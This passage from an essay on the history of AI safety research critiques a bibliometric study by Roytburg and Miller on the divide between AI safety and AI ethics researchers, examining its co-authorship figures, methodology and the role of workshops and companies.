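One criticism of safety workshops is that they gave safety researchers a place to meet without the people who study bias, fairness and other present harms. Roytburg and Miller argue that the two groups now work largely in isolation from each other, partly because they have separate conferences, funding and university departments.

They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, used a language model to remove irrelevant matches, and kept 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety terms, pure ethics if it matched only ethics terms, and mixed if it matched both. Of the papers, 9.5% were mixed. They classified each author in the same way, based on all of that author's papers combined.

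Roytburg and Miller then looked at co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category.

Part of this apparent split follows from how Roytburg and Miller labelled the authors. Under their definitions, a pure safety author can never have written a paper with a pure ethics author. If the joint paper matched any ethics terms, the first author would not be pure safety, and if it matched only safety terms, the second would not be pure ethics. They checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling removes this built-in effect, so the check can't show how much of the 83.1% the effect explains. Also, 51% of these authors were mixed, which doesn't suggest two completely separate groups.

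They also found that a few people connect the two groups. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the groups. But the figure is still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of this is probably a feature of the whole network. The small share of mixed papers is better evidence of a divide, although a paper that matched only one term could not count as mixed.

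Separate conferences are unlikely to be the main cause. Three of the 12 conferences specialise in ethics, fairness or security, and they published 1,603 papers. Even if all of these were among the 6,442 safety and ethics papers, at least 75% of the 6,442 would have come from general conferences such as NeurIPS and AAAI, where both groups publish. Roytburg and Miller's data begin in 2020 and include few workshops, so they can't directly show what effect the earlier meetings had.

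The organisers can reply that several of these meetings aimed to bring the groups together. The AAAI ethics series included both groups from the start, and *Safe Machine Learning* at ICLR in 2019 included fairness. The first session listed in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2022* (2022) covered bias, fairness and value alignment. At NeurIPS, SoLaR's *List of accepted papers* includes a talk on the robustness of language models and another on AI and culture on the same day.

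This is only a partial answer, because the ethics researchers in Austin and Phoenix mostly worked on how a machine should make moral decisions. Few of them studied discrimination by systems already in use, which much of the ethics side now studies. The criticism also fits *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* fairly well, since fairness wasn't among its themes.

The two sides also disagree about substance, which joint meetings don't resolve. Roytburg and Miller describe ethics researchers who think talk of extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming, and engineers who find calls for justice too vague to build into a system. They praise IASEAI, a newer association for both safety and ethics, but note that even its call for papers puts the two subjects in separate tracks.

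### How much credit do the workshops deserve?

Language models and the companies that sell them would probably have made safety a large subject after 2020 even without the earlier workshops. About half of the 106 titles in AAAI's 2026 alignment track mention language models, and many of those papers are about getting a model to break its rules or preventing this. Companies need that research when their products give dangerous answers.

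The companies also help run the meetings. Two of the five chairs of AAAI's first alignment track worked at Anthropic, and *San Diego Alignment Workshop* (2025) lists people from OpenAI and Anthropic on its programme committee.

The evidence that the workshops mattered is stronger for particular ideas and people, but still not conclusive. Researchers still cite the 2015 workshop as the corrigibility paper's formal place of publication, but MIRI had put the paper online three months earlier. Hadfield-Menell went from organising workshops to chairing a track at AAAI, but had also published the kind of research that builds a reputation in the field. AAAI might have created the track without the workshops, though it would have had fewer experienced people to ask to run it.
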